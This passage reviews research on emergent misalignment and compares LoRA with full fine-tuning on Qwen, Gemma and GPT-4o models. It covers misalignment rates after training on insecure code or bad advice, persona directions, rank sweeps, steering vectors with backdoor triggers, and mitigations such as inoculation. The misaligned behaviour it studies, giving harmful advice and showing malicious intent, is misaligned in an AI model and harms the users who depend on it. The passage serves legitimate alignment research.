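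Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity, because each attempt receives a single reward. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. If each reward carries one bit, the rewards provide at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Rank-1 LoRA matched the performance of full fine-tuning.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) has since made this result more precise with a larger set of comparisons. It covers nine Qwen3 and Llama models trained on four commercial datasets, with rank-64 LoRA adapters on all linear layers. Full fine-tuning's loss was never higher than LoRA's in the 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The average gap shrank from 0.008 nats (the natural-logarithm unit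 of loss) in the smallest model to 0.003 in the 32-billion-parameter one. In these experiments, the gap is small enough to ignore for most practical purposes.

In both studies, LoRA needed a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about 10 times higher, or perhaps 15 times in runs of under about 100 steps. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33, with best rates near 10⁻³ for LoRA and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. They caution that this ratio is imprecise because a wide range of learning rates gave almost the same loss. The studies also used different datasets and learning-rate schedules.

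Both studies used α = 32 with the standard α/r scaling. With these settings, how fast training starts under Adam doesn't depend on the rank, because dividing by r offsets the extra terms that a higher rank adds to BA. Drake and Eberstadt's rank-stabilized adapters started out about as fast as a standard adapter with these settings and a learning rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. That is 5.7 times the rate they used for full fine-tuning, a smaller ratio than either study recommends. So an unusually high learning rate for LoRA probably doesn't explain why they found misalignment only with LoRA.

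### A single direction in the activations

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how LoRA changes a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes for each token. They looked at models that apply what they learned in training to quite different kinds of questions. For example, a model trained only to choose risky options in invented scenarios may later describe itself as a risk-taker. They found that LoRA often produces this effect in roughly the same way as a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the activations to push the model toward some behaviour.

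They trained rank-64 adapters on Gemma 3 12B and focused on versions with an adapter in only one layer. They ran a training example and an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar through the model, and recorded what the adapter added to the activations at the last 20 tokens of each. Almost every pair of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was pushing activations along nearly the same line in both texts.

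At rank 1 this would be true by construction, because the adapter's output, b(a·x), is a multiple of b for every input x. A rank-64 adapter can push in 64 independent directions, so it is informative that this one mostly used a single direction. However, Wang and colleagues took absolute values of the similarities, so their measurement shows that the push stays along one line, but not whether its size or even its sign is constant.

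A stronger test replaces the adapter with a fixed vector. Wang and colleagues averaged the adapter's outputs into one vector and added it to the original model. In a task about identifying a hidden mathematical function, this worked about as well as the adapter in early layers, though less reliably. Vectors they trained directly matched or beat the LoRA adapters on all the tasks except the backdoor ones, where neither method generalized well. For the function task and another about hidden cities, they added the same vector only at the code names that stood for the function or city. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) later used a similar extraction to recover LoRA-trained behaviour with a single vector.

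A fixed vector can even produce behaviour that depends on the input. Wang and colleagues trained one to make the model choose risky options only when a backdoor trigger was present, and it worked on new examples of the same kind. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changes what the final token attends to, so that it picks up information from the trigger that leads to the risky choice.

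Wang and colleagues did not fully fine-tune any model, so their results cannot show whether the constant-vector account applies only to LoRA. The closest test is in *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026), which copied the KV cache from a LoRA fine-tuned model into the original model. The KV cache stores a key and a value vector for each token in the prompt, which attention uses when processing later tokens. If the original model then showed the trained behaviour, the fine-tuning must have acted largely by changing how the model represents earlier tokens.

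Using the fine-tuned model's cache in the original model transferred habits such as always answering in German and, to a substantial degree, misalignment. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on bad medical advice, 7.2% of its sampled answers were misaligned. The original model gave no misaligned answers by itself, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout the prompt and answer. Most of the effect came from a few positions, such as the fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn, which are identical in every training example. Skills such as extracting structured records mostly did not transfer. Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA may act like learned steering written into the prompt, activating behaviour that the original model can already produce.

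Full fine-tuning produced models that relied less on the cache. For habits like answering in German, the changed weights alone were often enough to produce the behaviour. But LoRA at a higher learning rate caused the same shift. Someone comparing a gentle LoRA run with a strong full fine-tuning run could easily have attributed the whole difference to the method.

### Why equal loss does not mean equal behaviour elsewhere

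Training loss depends only on the model's predictions for the training data, so two fine-tuning methods can produce models that make the same predictions on that data but different ones on other inputs. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero, and is trained to output 1 for the input (1, 0).

With full fine-tuning, gradient descent changes only w₁, because w₂ has no effect when x₂ is zero. The weights end at (1, 0). A rank-1 LoRA update has the form b × (a₁, a₂). If a starts at the random value (1, 1) and stays there, training has to raise b to 1, so the weights end at (1, 1). Both models fit the training example perfectly, but for the unrelated input (0, 1), the fully fine-tuned model still outputs 0, while the LoRA model outputs 1. Training both a and b lowers the LoRA model's output to about 0.79.

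The same thing happens in a larger matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues derive the first step of gradient descent for both methods, where x is the training input, g is the gradient at the layer's output and η is the learning rate:

Full fine-tuning: ΔW = −η g xᵀ

LoRA: ΔW = −η (α/r)² g xᵀAᵀA

For another input x′, the full update changes the output in proportion to x·x′, which is zero if x′ is at right angles to the training input x. The low-rank update changes it in proportion to (Ax)·(Ax′), which usually isn't zero even then, because the random matrix A maps all inputs into only r dimensions. For inputs at right angles, this unintended change is typically about 1/√r of the change on the training input, so it is as large as the intended change at rank 1 and about 18% of it at rank 32. This calculation covers one layer and one step, and real inputs overlap anyway, so it can't predict how much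 a trained language model will change. But it shows that the low-rank constraint itself can alter behaviour that the training data doesn't cover.

Experiments on real models also show that the three kinds of equality don't always occur together. O'Neill and colleagues found that loss predicted task quality well when they held the model, dataset and fine-tuning method fixed, but poorly across model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but performed worse on them.

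Models that perform equally well on a task can still behave differently outside it. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained LoRA models to similar accuracy with two settings of α, and one setting caused much more forgetting at high ranks. O'Neill and colleagues changed only the optimizer and got about the same task quality, but one optimizer preserved more of the models' general ability to follow instructions on all four datasets. Since changing one setting within a method can have this effect, matching LoRA and full fine-tuning on task score doesn't show that they behave the same outside the task.

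Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, point out that quite different weight updates can give similar predictions, while small differences in weights can have large effects. Finding an intruder dimension is therefore a reason to test a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour has changed.

*LoRA Without Regret* measured only loss and success at mathematics, so it can't show how the choice of method affects answers to unrelated questions, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that the choice doesn't matter. The research on forgetting does look beyond the training task, but a drop in a common-sense score is different from a new tendency to give harmful advice. Drake and Eberstadt found that the insecure-code model trained with LoRA was more misaligned than the one trained with full fine-tuning, so "LoRA forgets less" doesn't mean that LoRA leaves all other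 behaviour closer to the original. They also found that the two methods moved the model opposite ways along its persona direction, the direction in its activations that separates misaligned from aligned answers.

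## Does emergent misalignment appear under both LoRA and full fine-tuning?

Emergent misalignment appears under both methods for some data and models, but not for others. Both methods produce broadly misaligned models when the training data is overtly harmful advice. With insecure code, LoRA misaligned Qwen2.5-32B and full fine-tuning hardly did, but OpenAI's researchers misaligned GPT-4o by fully fine-tuning it on the same kind of data.

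### Harmful advice

In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues fully fine-tuned two of their models to test whether LoRA causes emergent misalignment by restricting how the weights can change. The misalignment also appeared under full fine-tuning. After one training pass over harmful advice, up to 36% of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers were misaligned, close to the 40% reached with LoRA. Gemma-3-12B reached 10% only after three passes.

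Gemma models were also harder to misalign with LoRA, so the low rate is probably due more to the model than to the fine-tuning method. Over 98% of Gemma's answers were still coherent after the longer training, so its rate is about the same whether it is calculated over all answers or only coherent ones.

Drake and Eberstadt extended the test to Qwen2.5-32B, using a dataset from Turner and colleagues of 7,049 answers that give bad medical advice. They fully fine-tuned both the base model, which is only pretrained, and the instruct model, which is also trained to follow instructions. After training on the bad advice, 22.12% of all the instruct model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.00% after the same training on good medical advice. The base model's figures were 21.25% and 0.88%. At 7 billion parameters, about 24% of all answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning on the bad advice.

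Two other harmful datasets had weaker effects in the 32-billion-parameter models. Averaged over the base and instruct models, 13.9% of all answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning on risky financial advice, and 6.4% were misaligned after full fine-tuning on extreme sports advice.

Drake and Eberstadt did not train LoRA adapters on the medical data, so their experiment can't show which method would have misaligned the model more. The closest figures are from Turner and colleagues, whose LoRA fine-tunes of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time, depending on the dataset. Those rates are higher than the 6% to 22% under full fine-tuning, but the two teams used different judges. Drake and Eberstadt also cite Anna Soligo and colleagues, who compared the two methods on a 14-billion-parameter model, again using overtly harmful text.

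Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found a larger effect with full fine-tuning than with LoRA. They used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning on two of their datasets, risky financial advice and subtly wrong professional advice, misaligned the model in all 24 runs, at rates from 17% to 37%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 28% to 34%, compared with 12% to 18% under LoRA. These rates exclude answers that were code, refusals or incoherent text.

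This gap may be due more to their choice of adapters than to LoRA in general. The adapters had rank 16 and covered only the query and value matrices, the kind of attention-only set-up that did worse in Thinking Machines' tests. A larger adapter might have closed the gap. Even so, these experiments rule out low-rank training as the sole cause of emergent misalignment.

### Insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B

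The contrast between 3.41% and 0.34% comes from an experiment with eight combinations of starting model, data and method. Drake and Eberstadt trained the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B on either 6,000 insecure-code answers or 6,000 secure answers to the same requests, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning in each case. Every run made one pass over the data and used the same plain-text prompt format, without the special markers that chat models normally receive. The LoRA adapters had rank 32, and full fine-tuning used twice the LoRA learning rate.

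They then asked each model the eight standard questions and collected at least 800 answers, which they judged with an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they ran themselves. They compared its verdicts on 678 answers with those of GPT-4o, the judge in the original study, and the two agreed about misalignment 97.8% of the time. The researchers also scored 100 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with Qwen3 on all of them.

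The table gives shares of all answers. The last column subtracts the rate for the matching secure-code model to exclude any misalignment that comes from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

| Starting model | Method | Misaligned after insecure code | Difference from secure code, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | LoRA | 3.41% | +3.31 (0.84 to 6.28) |
| Instruct | Full fine-tuning | 0.34% | +0.16 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
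| Base | LoRA | 1.84% | +1.41 (0.47 to 2.78) |
| Base | Full fine-tuning | 0.06% | −0.03 (−0.28 to 0.16) |

For both starting models, the LoRA interval lies entirely above the full fine-tuning interval. The LoRA intervals are wide partly because they account for variation between questions, and there are only eight questions. The difference also held across four training seeds.

The grid of learning rates and passes described earlier makes it unlikely that full fine-tuning just needed a different learning rate or more training. Its highest misalignment rate was 1.6% of coherent prose answers, or about seven out of 429. Misalignment also doesn't seem to have appeared early and then been trained away, since Drake and Eberstadt tested checkpoints throughout one run and never found more than 0.75% of all answers misaligned. The model was learning during that run, as its rate of writing insecure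 code rose from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% by step 67.

Models trained on insecure code often answer ordinary questions with code. The judge doesn't count these answers as misaligned, so a fine-tuning method that produces more of them could hide misalignment. The step-11 checkpoint is useful here because the model still answered mostly in prose. Of its 800 answers, 159 were code and six were misaligned.

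Drake and Eberstadt also fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model from the original study, and used chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for written reasoning before the answer, to get more prose. The share of prose rose from 26% to 88% in the plain format. Across four prompt conditions, with and without the reasoning, five of 385 coherent prose answers (1.3%) were misaligned, compared with 6.6% of coherent answers in their LoRA replication on the same model. The prompts were not identical, but this suggests that the contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning isn't limited to the general-purpose model.

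The LoRA rate is less certain than the near-zero rate for full fine-tuning. The learning-rate grid covered only full fine-tuning, so 3.41% describes a single LoRA recipe. Rank-32 LoRA on insecure code also gave different rates across the paper's experiments: 3.41% in the main comparison, 4.75% in the baseline for a test of preventive measures, and 5.1% in a comparison of ranks. All three are shares of all answers from Qwen2.5-32B. The last two each come from one training run, and a difference of one or two points between single runs is weak evidence.

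### Insecure code in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report the main counterexample in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Working at OpenAI, they fully fine-tuned the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, as Drake and Eberstadt say and the paper's appendix confirms. Training on 6,000 insecure-code answers made the model broadly misaligned, but training on secure code did not.

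Insecure code misaligned GPT-4o less than any of their other harmful datasets, which included incorrect advice about health, law and car maintenance. When they mixed good and bad examples, health advice caused misalignment once 25% of it was bad, while code needed 75%. Drake and Eberstadt found the same order when they fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, with a large effect from medical advice and almost none from code. The two teams disagree only about whether code has almost no effect.

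The difference in models is an obvious possible reason, but the experiments also differ in other ways. OpenAI's Wang and colleagues kept the original coding requests but had GPT-4o write new insecure answers to them. They asked 44 questions instead of eight. Their definition of misalignment was stricter, covering malicious intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. They also drew a new answer whenever the model refused, wrote nonsense or satire, or went off topic, for example by replying in code.

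The stricter definition makes misalignment harder to find, while drawing new answers makes it easier to find because code no longer dilutes the rate. Neither difference easily explains the disagreement. The Qwen model's rate stayed at or below 1.6% even among coherent prose answers, which exclude code. So full fine-tuning does not reliably prevent emergent misalignment from insecure code, and Drake and Eberstadt accept that their result depends on the model.

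This experiment had no LoRA runs, so it can't show whether the method matters for GPT-4o. Comparing it with the original GPT-4o result can't show this either, because the original method is unknown and the training settings differed greatly. The OpenAI researchers used batches of 64 examples, or about 94 weight updates for 6,000 examples, and a learning-rate multiplier of 0.2. The original run used batches of four, or 1,500 updates, and a multiplier of 2.

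### Insecure code with LoRA in other models

Training on insecure code with LoRA does not always cause misalignment either. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained rank-32 adapters with α = 64 on 12 open-weight models of up to 671 billion parameters. They had a judge score how each model completed 240 unfinished sentences, which they used instead of the eight questions. They counted a model as misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B met this standard with both training seeds, while three others met it with one of the two.

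Domingues and colleagues found even less misalignment on the eight standard questions. Their eight LoRA-trained models, none above 70 billion parameters, had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 after training on insecure code. But discrimination rose by 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, in their longer test of specific behaviours. The eight questions can therefore miss some effects of fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt relied on the same questions, so the near-zero rate for their fully fine-tuned models doesn't show that the rest of the models' behaviour was unchanged.

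Larger models seem to be more susceptible to emergent misalignment, although researchers disagree about where the effect begins. Drake and Eberstadt repeated their LoRA training at 7 and 14 billion parameters and found no more than about 2% of all answers misaligned at any rank. They conclude that the effect begins between 14 and 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently only above 200 billion.

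Costa and Vicente tested two large models. With rank-32 LoRA, Qwen3-235B averaged 61.0 out of 100 for alignment after training on insecure code and 82.1 after secure code. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, averaged 53.5 and 83.5. Factors other than size also matter. Drake and Eberstadt trained Gemma-2-27B until it wrote about twice as much insecure code as its control, but only 1.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5% for the control. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

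At rates this low, small choices can determine whether a study reports an effect. Turner and colleagues say that insecure code misaligned the Coder version of Qwen2.5-32B but not the ordinary chat version. Drake and Eberstadt did misalign the chat version, using LoRA. The prompt format may be part of the reason. When Drake and Eberstadt switched from plain text to the model's usual chat format, the rate fell from 4.8% to 2.1% of all answers.

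The length of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during each run and found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40 but was still no more misaligned than its secure-code control. For GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. Two methods compared after the same number of passes may therefore be at different stages of this process. In Qwen2.5-32B, the misalignment rate was still near zero after three passes of full fine-tuning, which makes it somewhat less likely that training simply stopped too early.

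If neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning misaligns a model, comparing them on that model doesn't show whether the choice of method matters. The most informative comparisons would use the very large models where LoRA has its clearest effect, but none of these studies fully fine-tuned an open-weight model with more than 32 billion parameters.

### Two rank sweeps that disagree

If full fine-tuning suppresses the effect of insecure code because it has more freedom to change the weights, higher-rank LoRA might suppress it too. Drake and Eberstadt tested this on Qwen2.5-32B, with one training run at each of four ranks and 800 answers per run.

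| Rank | Misaligned, share of all answers | Misaligned, share of coherent prose answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

The rate falls with each increase in rank. Part of the fall in the second column comes from higher-rank models answering in code more often, since the rate drops to an eighth of its starting value among all answers but only to a fifth among coherent prose answers. The difference between ranks 8 and 32 is 2.3 points, not much more than the 1.7 points between the highest and lowest rank-32 results in the same paper. The drop from rank 1 to rank 64 is far too large for that kind of variation to explain.

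A year earlier, Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, had found a different pattern. Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the insecure-code data at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds for each. Models trained at higher ranks always learned the coding task better, as measured by loss on held-out examples. Misalignment started low, rose to a peak at a rank of about 50, and then fell. Drake and Eberstadt's results would predict a steady decline from rank 2 to about rank 50 instead of a rise.

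Cundy tested more ranks and used more seeds, but found much less misalignment, only around 2% overall. At that rate, a sample of 800 answers would contain 16 misaligned ones, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.2%, so a peak is difficult to distinguish from noise. Most of the effect came from two questions, one asking for a wish and one about making a quick buck. Other questions followed different patterns or showed almost no misalignment at any rank.

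For every rank above 192 in the sweep, Cundy stored the model's weights at 4 bits to fit the larger adapters in memory, so the five highest ranks differ from the others in precision as well as rank. Cundy also warns that models with lower loss tended to answer in code, which the judge often scored as incoherent. Removing incoherent answers therefore left a different selection of answers at each rank.

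Both sweeps may also have changed the speed of training. Under rank-stabilized scaling, if α and the learning rate stay fixed, the early effect of training with Adam grows as

r × α/√r = α√r

and a rank-64 adapter starts out eight times as fast as a rank-1 adapter. Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints suggest that faster training should bring on misalignment sooner. That could contribute to the rise at low ranks in Cundy's sweep, but it would work against the fall that Drake and Eberstadt found.

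Other comparisons of rank are inconclusive. Nghiem and colleagues found that misalignment rose with rank between 4 and 128, but they tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Turner and colleagues misaligned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a single rank-1 adapter. The model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time after training on sports advice, 16% after medical advice and 21.5% after financial advice. This shows that changing one direction in one matrix can be enough to cause misalignment, but they raised both the learning rate and the scaling factor to get this result. *An Emergent Mirage*, which follows their set-up, lists a rank-1 learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the rate it uses at rank 32.

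Both rank sweeps on insecure code found less misalignment at high ranks than at some lower ones, but neither shows that high-rank LoRA becomes equivalent to full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt measured a misalignment rate of 1.3% at rank 64, the highest they tried, which is about four times the 0.34% under full fine-tuning. Cundy still found statistically significant misalignment at the high ranks, but could not fully fine-tune the model because the training software did not support splitting it across several GPUs.

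## Why might a low-rank update make a model broadly misaligned?

In 2025, a reading group at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, proposed that emergent misalignment happens because LoRA limits what training can change. Cundy, who described the idea alongside the rank sweep on insecure code, argues that a LoRA update has too little capacity to build a new, narrow skill such as writing insecure code. On this account, training can still lower the loss by strengthening something the model already has. Pretrained models can imitate many kinds of writer, including a malicious one who would write insecure code. Once training has strengthened that character, it also appears when someone asks about marriage or money.

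Full fine-tuning has enough freedom to teach the model just the skill, so learning it depends less on changing the model's character. Cundy expected very low ranks to have little effect of any kind and misalignment to peak at intermediate ranks, as it did in that sweep. Drake and Eberstadt found the most misalignment at rank 1, so their version of the hypothesis depends on even a rank-1 update being enough to amplify the character. As Cundy acknowledges, the misalignment that remained at high ranks suggests limited capacity isn't the only cause.

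"Capacity" here has to mean the number of directions in which an update can change the weights, because a rank-32 adapter can store far more information than the insecure-code dataset contains. A new skill might need small changes along more directions than a low-rank update can use. Cundy's finding that higher ranks always fitted held-out insecure code better supports this idea. Drake and Eberstadt's evidence is weaker because their models wrote insecure code at rates of 1.4%, 3.2%, 1.4% and 5.4% at ranks 1, 8, 32 and 64, so the improvement depends mostly on the single run at rank 64.

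Raising the rank could also reduce misalignment even if the skill needed no extra capacity, because a low-rank update's side effects on unrelated inputs shrink as its rank grows.

### Finding a persona direction

To test the hypothesis, researchers need a way to measure whether training has turned up a misaligned character. They look for it in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to as the model processes a token. In Qwen2.5-32B this vector has 5,120 numbers. Drake and Eberstadt averaged it over misaligned answers and over aligned answers, then subtracted:

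p = (mean activation on misaligned answers) − (mean activation on aligned answers)

This is the persona direction. They then ran a fixed set of texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and called the average change in activations Δ. The cosine between the two,

cos(Δ, p) = Δ·p / (‖Δ‖ ‖p‖),

is positive if fine-tuning moved the model toward its misaligned answers and negative if it moved the model away. Because the texts are fixed, the measurement doesn't depend on whether the model prefers to answer in prose or code.

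A direction can separate two groups of answers without causing the difference between them, so Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the persona direction affects behavior. They added the direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining. Over three training seeds, 2.83% of the second model's answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added random vectors of the same length. They also removed the persona direction from the activations of the model it came from, which they had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. That model's misalignment rate fell from 21.4% to 9.8% of all answers, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. The direction therefore accounts for some but not all of the misalignment.

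The hypothesis also requires the character to exist before the harmful training. In the base model, a persona direction already separated misaligned from aligned answers well, with an AUC of about 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides more direct evidence from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had the model read the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of persona directions. Adding these directions to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

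These experiments support the idea that fine-tuning amplifies a character the model already has, but they don't show that low capacity causes the amplification. Nadaf trained only LoRA models, so there were no fully fine-tuned models to compare them with. OpenAI's Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that was active in every misaligned model they examined, and those models came from full fine-tuning. Steering GPT-4o toward the feature made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Full fine-tuning can therefore amplify a persona too, and it is unclear why it didn't when Qwen2.5-32B was trained on insecure code.

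### Tests on Qwen2.5-32B

Drake and Eberstadt first measured the cosine between the persona direction and the change in activations after training on insecure code. It was +0.17 at LoRA rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 under full fine-tuning, compared with about zero for random directions. Even at rank 1, the persona direction accounts for only about 3% of the squared length of the change (0.17²), so most of the change was in other directions.

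They conclude from the change of sign that full fine-tuning isn't simply LoRA at a very high rank. But the highest rank they tested was 64, and the cosine was still falling there, so it might turn negative at higher ranks. The negative value also has little to do with insecure code. Over four seeds, full fine-tuning of the instruct model gave an average cosine of −0.073 on insecure code and −0.065 on secure code. LoRA gave a clearly positive cosine on insecure code and about zero on secure code, so only the LoRA result is specific to the harmful data. The persona direction came from misaligned LoRA models, which could inflate the LoRA cosines but doesn't easily explain the negative ones.

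A second direction helps to rule out the explanation that fine-tuning misaligns a model by undoing the training that made it a helpful assistant. Drake and Eberstadt measured this undoing along the difference in activations between the base and instruct models. All four fine-tuned instruct models had moved back toward the base model, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80, whether they were trained on secure or insecure code and whichever method was used. Only one of the four was broadly misaligned, so this shared drift can't explain the difference.

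They next examined the weights, which don't depend on the choice of test texts. They measured how strongly each update projected onto the persona direction, relative to a random update of the same size. For the instruct model, the ratio was 3.7 for LoRA on insecure code, 1.7 for LoRA on secure code, and about 1.4 for full fine-tuning on either dataset. Low rank alone therefore doesn't concentrate an update on the persona direction. However, a similar measurement works poorly on the medical model, which is far more misaligned. Its update scored 2.4 on the persona direction and 2.0 on an unrelated sentiment direction, so a low score doesn't show that a model is aligned.

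Under the hypothesis, turning up the persona also helps the model fit the data. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt moved the original instruct model's activations slightly along the persona direction and measured how the training loss changed. The slope was −0.52 on insecure code, so the loss fell as they moved toward the persona. It was −0.37 on secure code and about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code had shrunk to −0.004, so moving toward the persona hardly affected the loss. This counts against the idea that full fine-tuning suppresses a persona that would still be useful. In the original model, however, the slope was about 70% as steep on secure code as on insecure code, and training on secure code doesn't misalign the model, so most of the persona's apparent usefulness is not specific to insecure code.

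Another possibility is that full fine-tuning strengthened the persona early in training and later weakened it. The model's answers at the checkpoints showed no such phase. Drake and Eberstadt also looked for traces of one in the final update, using the singular value decomposition to keep only its strongest components. The cosine with the persona direction was −0.12 for the strongest component alone and −0.08 both for the strongest 32 and for the whole update. If the strongest components had pushed toward the persona and weaker ones had cancelled that push, the cosine for the strongest components would have been positive.

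They infer that full fine-tuning built a separate mechanism for insecure code from the start, but the evidence is thin. The model fully fine-tuned on insecure code finished with an insecure-code rate of 10.8%, while the control trained on secure code finished at 9.7% and reached 17.2% at one checkpoint. The insecure-code model's programs did score lower for security on average from step 20 onward, so it had learned something from the flaws, but the difference was only about five points by the end.

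The last test concerned the size of the update. Full fine-tuning changed the activations about 1.75 times as much as rank-1 LoRA, and perhaps a smaller change would have forced the model to rely on the persona. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the full fine-tuning with a penalty,

λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

which grows as the weights θ move away from their starting values θ₀.

| Penalty λ | Misaligned, share of all answers | Rate of writing insecure code | Coherent answers |
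|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.62% | 0.0% | 99% |
| 10⁻² | 1.12% | 0.0% | 99% |

The penalty did not produce broad misalignment. The two strongest settings provide little evidence, because the model had stopped learning the task. At the weakest setting, the model wrote insecure code about as rarely as the rank-1 and rank-32 LoRA models did, but it was far less misaligned than either. The size of the update is therefore an unlikely explanation, although each setting had only one training run.

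### Two proposed routes

Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice misaligns Qwen2.5-32B, so broad misalignment doesn't always require limited capacity. Drake and Eberstadt therefore propose two routes to it. If the data is "far" from broad misalignment, as they believe insecure code is, a low-capacity method amplifies the persona as a shortcut, while a higher-capacity method learns the narrow task separately. If the data is "near", as with medical advice, fitting it leads to broad misalignment under any method.

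The medical model's weights are consistent with this explanation. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest directions in its update, misalignment rose steadily with the number of directions they kept, so it was spread over many of them.

Distance is harder to define. The next table shows that it isn't simply how harmful the training answers look. The table's last two columns come from fully fine-tuned models, and the misalignment rate is the share of all answers that were misaligned, averaged over the base and instruct versions.

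| Dataset | Rated explicitness of harm | Size of loss slope along the persona direction | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |

Ranking the datasets by loss slope gives the same order as ranking them by misalignment rate. With four datasets, this would happen by chance one time in 24. But the researchers measured the slope after full fine-tuning, when they could have tested the model's behaviour directly, so it doesn't yet predict misalignment in advance. At 7 billion parameters, the slope for medical advice was only 0.013, even though about 24% of that model's answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt warn against comparing slopes between model sizes and call the method tentative. Their direct geometric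 measure of distance barely distinguished medical advice from code.

Their account also predicts broad misalignment from LoRA on medical advice, the one combination of data and method they did not test. The LoRA results of Edward Turner and colleagues fit this prediction, but they are only weak support because either route would produce them. A more useful experiment would compare how much misalignment each method causes on the same harmful advice. Nghiem and colleagues found more with full fine-tuning than with LoRA. With LoRA, the average misalignment rate rose from 7% at rank 4 to 29% at rank 128, under a scaling rule that keeps the initial speed of training about equal across ranks. This trend is the opposite of the one on insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B, but it would be expected if harmful advice takes the direct route and extra capacity helps the model learn it.

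Nghiem and colleagues also compared how the two methods changed activations. On harmful advice, the two methods' changes had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91, with no reversal like the one in Qwen2.5-32B. However, they measured the changes along only seven directions, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. High cosines are much easier to get with seven numbers than with thousands. In their Llama and Gemma models, even harmless mathematics training moved activations in almost the same direction as bad medical advice. They did not fully fine-tune any model on insecure code, so they didn't test the case where Drake and Eberstadt found the reversal.

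GPT-4o is a more serious problem for the account, because full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may be nearer to broad misalignment for GPT-4o than for Qwen2.5-32B, but they present this as a hypothesis and can't measure the distance in GPT-4o. If researchers infer the distance from whether a model becomes misaligned, no result could contradict the theory. They need a way to measure it before training, which they can then test on other models. So far, the detailed evidence comes only from the Qwen2.5 family.

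### Remedies that work in one case and backfire in another

If the persona is a shortcut, making it less useful should prevent the misalignment. Inoculation does this by adding a harmless explanation for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. Another way is to remove the persona direction from the activations throughout training. Drake and Eberstadt also tried steering away from the persona during training by subtracting a multiple of its direction.

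The table compares the main results. Its rates should only be compared within a row, because Nadaf used different questions and a different judge.

| Intervention | Model, method and data | Rate without it | Rate with it | Same operation with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 32B, LoRA, insecure code | 4.75% | 0.0% | — |
| Removing the persona direction during training | 32B, LoRA, insecure code | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
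| Removing several persona directions during training (Nadaf) | 14B, LoRA, harmful advice | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
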